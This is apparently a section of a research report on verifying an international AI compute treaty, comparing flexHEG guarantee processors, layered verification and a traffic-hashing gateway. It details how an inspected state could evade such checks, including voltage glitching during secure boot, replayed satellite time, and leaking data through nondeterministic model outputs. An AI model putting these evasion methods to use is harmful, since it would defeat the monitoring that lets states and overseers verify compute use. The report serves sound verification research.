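A counter can't reveal days on which the chip signed nothing. If the chip were off for ten days, the owner would have 20 reports numbered 213 to 232, and the live reply would be number 233. The numbers would be consecutive even though ten dates were missing. A separate counter that increases at every start-up would show whether someone had restarted the machine, but not whether the accelerator had worked while its secure element was off. To prevent that, designers would have to make the accelerator unable to compute without the secure element.

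### One-way links, couriers and inspectors

Full reports and software updates are too long to read over the telephone. A site could send reports out through a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter inside the building and only a receiver outside. Nothing can travel back through the link, so an attacker can't use it to send commands in. But the verifying state also can't use it to send a nonce or ask the site to resend a lost report.

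*CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (Diikun, 2026) describes a working version for phones that needs no cable. One phone shows a changing pattern on its screen, and another reads it with its camera. The message includes the complete attestation from the first phone's secure element. The sending phone splits the data into fragments of up to 675 bytes and also sends mixtures of them, so the receiver can reconstruct missed pieces without requesting them. On Apple devices, the receiver can check the attestation offline against a stored copy of the manufacturer's root certificate. Android's version may require Google's online service, and a treaty chip with the same requirement would be unsuitable for a disconnected site. Diikun does not claim that the recorded time is correct.

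Site owners have a different worry about links into the site, which is that attackers could use them. Grumer, Olsson and Popa's *Secure Data Communication for Nuclear Monitoring at the Swedish NDC* describes bringing live test-ban data into a secure Swedish network as "continuous exposure" that gives attackers a lasting way in. The operator of a military data centre would probably object to a live feed of random values for the same reason, and could reasonably insist on typing them in by hand.

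Even untrusted couriers can carry disks of reports, because they can't change a signed report unnoticed. If the site sent out the report's hash earlier, they can't swap the report for a newer one either. They can still delay or lose a disk, so the site should keep a copy until the verifying state confirms that the disk arrived.

Unlike a courier from the inspected state, inspectors can send a live nonce, compare clocks and look at the seals. They could also leave behind a sealed device with its own clock and key, much like an IAEA camera. It would send every accelerator a fresh nonce once an hour and store the replies. For 1,000 accelerators, this would produce 720,000 replies in thirty days. At ten kilobytes each, they would take up 7.2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

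This device would give the verifying state hourly checks without any outside connection, and inspectors would have to examine only one clock closely at each visit instead of a thousand. The owner would have a month between visits to attack the device, and if the attack succeeded, every reply in the device's memory would be suspect. The inspected state would also have to accept its rival's equipment inside a secret building, but it could keep the device permanently and let inspectors take only the replies, after its own staff had read them.

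### Getting new lists in and reports out

The verifying state can check reports at its own headquarters, using its latest reference values and revocation lists. It needs to send these to the site only if equipment there must use them, such as an inspectorate's sealed device that checks the replies or an accelerator that must accept or reject an order to change its treaty rule.

Crawford and Chadwick recognised this problem at their monitoring stations. If an official loses the authority to send commands, a disconnected station may keep accepting that official's commands because the revocation hasn't reached it. If the authority revokes the official's key on day 2 but its new list doesn't reach the site until day 30, the old key still works for those 28 days. Crawford and Chadwick suggest requiring more than one official to issue the same command, although the organisation had not yet implemented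 this when they wrote.

A treaty could add an expiry date to each revocation list, set a few days after the next planned visit, and have chips refuse new commands once that date had passed. It could also number the lists and have each chip permanently store the highest number it had received, so the owner couldn't reinstall an old list. At ten frames a second, a screen and camera using fragments of Diikun's size could transfer a four-megabyte list in about ten minutes, or half an hour if everything were sent three times.

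New reference values should enter the site together with the firmware they describe, in a package that both states have signed. If the firmware arrived first, an on-site checker would reject a legitimate update. The verifying state should also keep the old values, because reports made before the update contain the old measurements.

The inspected state will want to limit what leaves the site, because a month of dated reports could show when a military data centre was busy and when machines broke down, even if every verdict was "pass". The site could release only the daily combined hash and let inspectors read the reports there, as the IAEA does with some of its camera recordings. This would reveal less, but the verifying state might learn of a "fail" up to thirty days late. A separate daily "pass" or "fail" for the whole site would shorten that delay without identifying individual machines.

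### False satellite time and lost power

Satellite navigation signals can supply accurate time without an internet connection, and the test-ban stations rely on them. But an accelerator's owner controls the antenna and can feed it false signals. Inside GNSS's *How could GNSS users determine in real time* calls altered satellite signals a serious and growing concern and discusses cryptographic authentication as a defence. Authentication would stop an owner from inventing a future date, but the owner could still record genuine signals and play them back later, which would make the clock run behind.

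The chip can detect large changes by comparing the satellite time with its own clock. If that clock drifts by at most 52 seconds a month, the chip should refuse a correction of several hours and record the attempt. An owner could still shift the time by a second or two a day, but would gain little. The states may also disagree about which satellites to trust, because the United States operates GPS and China operates BeiDou.

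A receiver that no one has tampered with can also record the wrong date. GPS satellites have traditionally sent the week as a number that returns to zero every 1,024 weeks. After a reset, an uncorrected receiver can record dates about 19.6 years too early, according to GFZ, the German geoscience research centre. A treaty report made in December 2026 would then be dated 2007. The verifying state could tell from the random value in the report that the date was wrong, so it could still use the report.

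Power cuts are harder to interpret, because a gap in the record could come from a failed battery or from an owner who stopped the clock on purpose. The CTBTO's tests for new stations include recovery from a power cut and loss of the satellite signal, according to Herrington, Rembold and colleagues in *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*. An accelerator should pass similar tests before a treaty relies on it. If its clock loses the time, it should mark the time as unknown instead of restarting from a default date, keep its old counter value, and wait for a new random value from outside.

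The treaty also needs a rule for the missing time. One option is to count it as if the accelerator had run at full speed throughout, which would remove any benefit from stopping the clock. A three-day gap would then count as about 10²⁰ operations, a tenth of the monthly allowance. But a chip that was broken for the whole thirty days would be counted as having performed 1.04 × 10²¹ operations, and would exceed the limit without running at all. To avoid this, the owner would need a way to prove that a machine was off, for example by handing it to inspectors or leaving it under their seal until it was repaired.

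## Proposed treaty hardware: flexHEG, layered verification and network gateways

Nuclear inspectors often install their own sealed instruments beside a host state's equipment so that they don't have to rely on it. Researchers have proposed similar additions to AI data centres, which differ mainly in how much they rely on the attestation chain. FlexHEG would add a signing device to each accelerator. A layered scheme would keep the chip's signature but compare it with other kinds of evidence. A network gateway would not need signatures from accelerators.

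### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

FlexHEG stands for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small computer called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world and read everything that passes between them. The processor's design would be open source, so engineers from rival states could examine it.

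A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), explains that a separate processor helps because it can be small and simple enough for outsiders to review, as Caliptra is. If it also controls the only path in and out of the accelerator, the verifying state can treat the accelerator as a black box.

Secure elements from two rival makers would both sign whatever operation count the accelerator reported. A guarantee processor could partly solve this problem by repeating a random sample of the accelerator's calculations and comparing the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the processing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to check one of that chip's 192 main computing units. A mismatch would expose a false declaration, but matching results would not rule out calculations that the owner never declared.

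### How the processor identifies itself and signs

Each guarantee processor holds a private key that identifies it to the verifying state and to the other processors in the cluster. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the operator first declares which devices will exchange data. Each processor then looks up its partners' public keys, creates a random session key and sends it to them encrypted. Devices outside the declared group can't read the traffic.

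The table of public keys serves as a certificate authority. The accelerator's manufacturer would normally supply it, but Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory should publish its own table so that others can compare them. Comparing the tables would expose a fictitious device listed in only one, but not a copied key. A compromised device could also read or fake traffic from every partner that had sent it a session key.

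The verdict is a certificate, signed by the processor, stating that the accelerator met a particular guarantee. The owner decides whether to show it to anyone. The certificate would still need a nonce, and any limit over time would still depend on the processor's clock.

Guarantee processors could also close a loophole in the hypothetical treaty that lets 100,000 accelerators train one very large model together while each stays below the limit. Petrie and Aarne propose counting every operation that could have contributed to a result, on any chip. Each processor keeps a list of chips with an operation count for each, and attaches the list to any data it sends. The recipient adds any chips missing from its own list. If a chip is on both lists, the recipient keeps the higher count.

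Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If messages carried only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, counting its own operations twice. A list with a separate entry for each accelerator would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange during training.

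An owner might try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as ordinary data. To prevent this, the processor could hash all incoming data and accept it only if an auditor had inspected it or had recorded the same hash months earlier. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and a total of more than two years of waiting.

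### Who can change the rules

A guarantee processor would accept new firmware or rules only if k of n authorised parties had signed them. Choosing k and n involves the same trade-off as for root keys. The processor would hash the update, check each signature against its list of signers, ignore duplicates and install the update once it had k valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. An update could also change the list of signers, so the parties would have to guard that power most carefully.

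Owners might refuse to install an update they disliked. This matters little if the processor only issues verdicts, because each certificate identifies the rules it applied. If the processor also has to enforce new rules, Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could block the accelerator unless the owner installed an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. As with expiring licences, the signers could then shut down a rival's data centres by not signing the next update. Petrie and Aarne consider a minimum set of permissions that nobody could revoke, which might let the accelerator run only at reduced speed, but a flaw in those permissions could not be repaired without the owners' cooperation.

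### The enclosure and other unfinished work

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a treaty that only has to detect cheating. A treaty that has to prevent it would need an enclosure that disabled the accelerator before the owner could interfere. They suggest methods such as discharging capacitors into the chip and igniting nanothermite, which burns at very high temperatures, on its surface.

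Cooling makes either kind of enclosure harder to build. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to flow through an enclosure meant to keep tools out. One idea is to pass the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside.

Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but Petrie and Aarne still judge that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. They can't estimate the effort required per device, which would greatly affect how many a state could open. One laboratory would need about 1,900 years to open 100,000 enclosures undetected if each took a week, but less than two years if each took ten minutes.

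The report divides the remaining work into four projects.

| Project | Main problem | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Adapting seals, locks and cameras to hot machines that need repairs | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | Assessing existing network cards and designing an open processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Record of the computation | Describing every operation in a common language and confirming that it took place | About 24 person-years |
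| Automatic checks | Deciding from those records whether work spread over many chips obeyed a rule | 4 person-years for basic rules, at least 10 more for harder ones |

The estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. The third project is the most ambitious. If each accelerator produced ten kilobytes of records a second, 100,000 of them would produce a gigabyte a second, too much for every device to keep a full copy. It is also unclear how easily an owner could forge the whole record by falsifying what the processor reads from the accelerator's memory.

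Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which takes high-resolution power measurements. It tests a source of data for the guarantee processor, but not the enclosure or the signing. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

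### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification so that a treaty does not depend on a single device. Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, they argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The first layer is the accelerator's own security features. If accelerator 4471 signed a false "pass", the other five layers might provide evidence against it.

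| Layer | What might reveal the violation | What might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't match the declared work | A tap whose processor comes from the accelerator's maker |
| Power meters and other sensors | More power use than the declared work should need | A flaw shared with the computers that repeat the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | An engineer reports the secret run | A small, loyal team |
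| Interviews with staff | Two engineers give conflicting accounts | Good preparation |
| National intelligence | An agency intercepts messages about the run | Strict secrecy |

The first layer relies on secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware signed with an approved key, and on an attestation key that nobody can extract. Secure boot also has to refuse old versions with known flaws and withstand physical interference. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which the owner alters the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Repeating the check makes the attack harder. A chip that also hashes its firmware, as Caliptra does, would still record the altered version's hash unless the owner disturbed that step too.

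In new chips, a verifier chosen by both states could hold the key that approves firmware, instead of the manufacturer, much as an inspectorate could hold the owner's key in Caliptra. The states would still have to compare finished chips with their design to rule out a second, hidden key. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an open research problem, along with developing open designs for secure boot and tamper-proofing and getting them into leading chips. They also advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would be a sensible rule for firmware too.

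### When layers fail together

Whether the layers are "largely independent", as Baker and colleagues call them, depends on who makes the equipment. Their example of a network tap is flexHEG, and Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for a guarantee processor. Nvidia's ConnectX is one of the cards they would assess first. If a treaty paired that card with an Nvidia accelerator, one company would sign the firmware for both. Its government could then order it to produce a false "pass" from the accelerator and a matching false record from the card.

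Two products can also fail together without any conspiracy if they use the same code. For example, a faulty Infineon software library weakened both national identity cards and the security chips in laptops.

If three technical layers each miss a certain violation 10 percent of the time and fail independently, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw defeats all of them, the chance of missing the violation rises to about 5.1 percent, and adding more layers with the same flaw could not bring it below 5 percent.

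Buying each layer from a different maker and having different teams write the firmware would help. The layers that depend on people are valuable partly because they share no hardware with the accelerator, though a government that frightens whistleblowers can also coach the people inspectors interview. Baker and colleagues think these layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

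### A gateway without a jointly trusted processor

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, start from the difficulty of getting two rivals to trust the same chip. They place a gateway on every cable between a data centre's accelerators and the outside world. The verifying state receives hashes of the traffic but not the traffic itself. For data leaving the site, the process works like this:

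1. Each state supplies a random-number generator. Both commit to a number before revealing it, and the gateway combines the two, so neither state can choose the result.
2. A component called an active warden uses these numbers to overwrite parts of each packet's address information in which someone could hide a message.
3. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry much of a message either.
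4. The verifying state's processor hashes the contents and sends the hashes out over a separate optical fibre.
5. A passive splitter, which simply divides the beam of light, gives the inspected state a copy, so it can confirm that nothing except hashes is leaving.

The verifying state can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. The inspected state sends that data to a secure facility, which repeats the AI computation and checks that the output has the same hash. The sampling formula used for seals applies here too. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. As more of the declared work passes these checks, less of the cluster's computing time could have gone to undeclared work.

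Each state relies on its own components and monitors the other's through splitters. Even if the inspected state had extracted every key from its accelerators, the hashes would still be correct. The secure facility might still rely on attestation, because one proposal that Cankaya and colleagues cite would run the repeated computations under confidential computing. As an alternative, they suggest using identical but untrusted hardware and controlling what can leave it.

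### What the gateway could miss

The gateway is designed to catch the results of secret work as they leave the building, but it doesn't directly stop the work. A state could train a forbidden model and use it only inside, so a treaty that limited training would also need the repeated computations, or taps on the cables between accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe such taps in later work.

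The states must also be sure that no other link exists. A hidden radio transmitter or a signal sent through the power supply would bypass the gateway, so inspectors would have to rule these out.

An owner could also hide data in ordinary AI answers. Repeating a computation doesn't always give exactly the same output, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these differences can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that always gives identical outputs on identical hardware could close most of this channel. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published components for such software in 2026.

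The inspected state worries instead that the hashes could reveal its tokens. If each hash covered a single token, the verifying state could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and use the resulting table to look up the token behind each hash. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Other engineers have built wardens that work at this speed, and the optical splitters and hashing hardware are already on sale. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. People trying to defeat the device would still need to test it.

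The three designs respond differently to the same failures.

| Failure | FlexHEG | Six layers | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maker keeps copies of signing keys | Its government can forge verdicts | The chip's verdict is worthless, but other layers may contradict it | The traffic hashes are unaffected |
| Approved firmware has a hidden flaw | Verdicts may be false until the signers approve a repair | Every layer that uses the same code may fail | Each state can check the other's component against its own copy of the output |
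| The owner opens the equipment | The enclosure should erase the keys or show damage | Sensors or staff may reveal it | The owner may add a link that avoids the gateway |

### How long it would take

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate flexHEG's feasibility as "medium", meaning that it needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. Petrie and Aarne's figure of 50 to 90 person-years would fall well within that. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

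*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It puts flexHEG in the "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are plausible but lack working prototypes. It rates remote attestation as "near-term" when built on commercial hardware, but as "requires R&D" when it has to resist a state with physical access to the chips.

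| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Trusted execution environments good enough for a treaty | 1–4 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | FlexHEG, possibly added to existing chips | 2–5 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG added to existing chips, if integration is straightforward | 2–4 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into new chips that then replace older ones | 3.7–7.9 years |
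| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Development of on-chip mechanisms, then widespread use | 1.5–4 years, then 4 more |

The longest estimates include time for new chips to replace old ones, while the shorter ones mostly assume engineers can modify machines already in use. The estimate in the last row roughly agrees with Petrie and Aarne's longer one, but this is weak confirmation because the last row comes from earlier work by Aarne, who also helped design flexHEG.

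*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes confidential computing as limited to single GPUs, which is out of date because Nvidia's Blackwell generation already protects groups of eight. The paper's stricter rating for treaty use still seems right after attacks such as TEE.fail.

The paper also warns that states can require new features in nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make them, a period that might end between about 2032 and 2036. If development began at the end of 2026, the paper's estimates would put widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the largest planned data centres, but that now looks unlikely.

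### Can existing accelerators serve?

The strongest reason to use existing chips is that they could be deployed sooner. Scher and Thiergart point out that a processor placed beside an accelerator can run much slower than the accelerator, so more factories could make it. They estimate that a version that only checks location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspections can also make up for weaker hardware.

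They also describe a way to restrict training that needs no attestation. Engineers would divide accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's text but not the data that groups exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could verify the arrangement with cameras and existing network equipment. However, the slow connections would also obstruct permitted work with images and video. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites research showing that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

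Petrie and Aarne identify several places to attach a guarantee processor to an existing server, each with drawbacks. A replacement network card can inspect data travelling between servers, but data that GPUs exchange over NVLink doesn't pass through it. A device in a spare expansion slot could read the accelerator's memory, but the owner might feed it false readings, and Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks such access. A firmware update could use processors already inside the GPU, which are much harder to interfere with, but Nvidia would have to sign it.

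These weaknesses are the argument for making new chips. A guarantee processor built into the same piece of silicon as the accelerator would be difficult to bypass or remove, and smugglers couldn't divert chips before it was added. Scher and Thiergart also think existing accelerators are probably insecure against the most capable states, because they don't appear to have undergone extremely rigorous testing. Baker and colleagues accept that on-chip verification may require replacing insecure chips, but think network taps and sensors could work with some of them.

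Existing accelerators therefore look usable if the treaty doesn't require them to sign anything, since their keys may already have leaked. A separate processor with a fresh key avoids this problem, but it has to get an accurate record of the accelerator's work from outside that chip.

A treaty signed in the next few years would probably have to start by enclosing existing machines and inspecting them frequently, then require built-in processors in new ones. Using figures from Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that an older generation of chips remains useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. During that time the inspected state would have both kinds of machine, and could put a forbidden training run on the kind whose checks were easier to evade.
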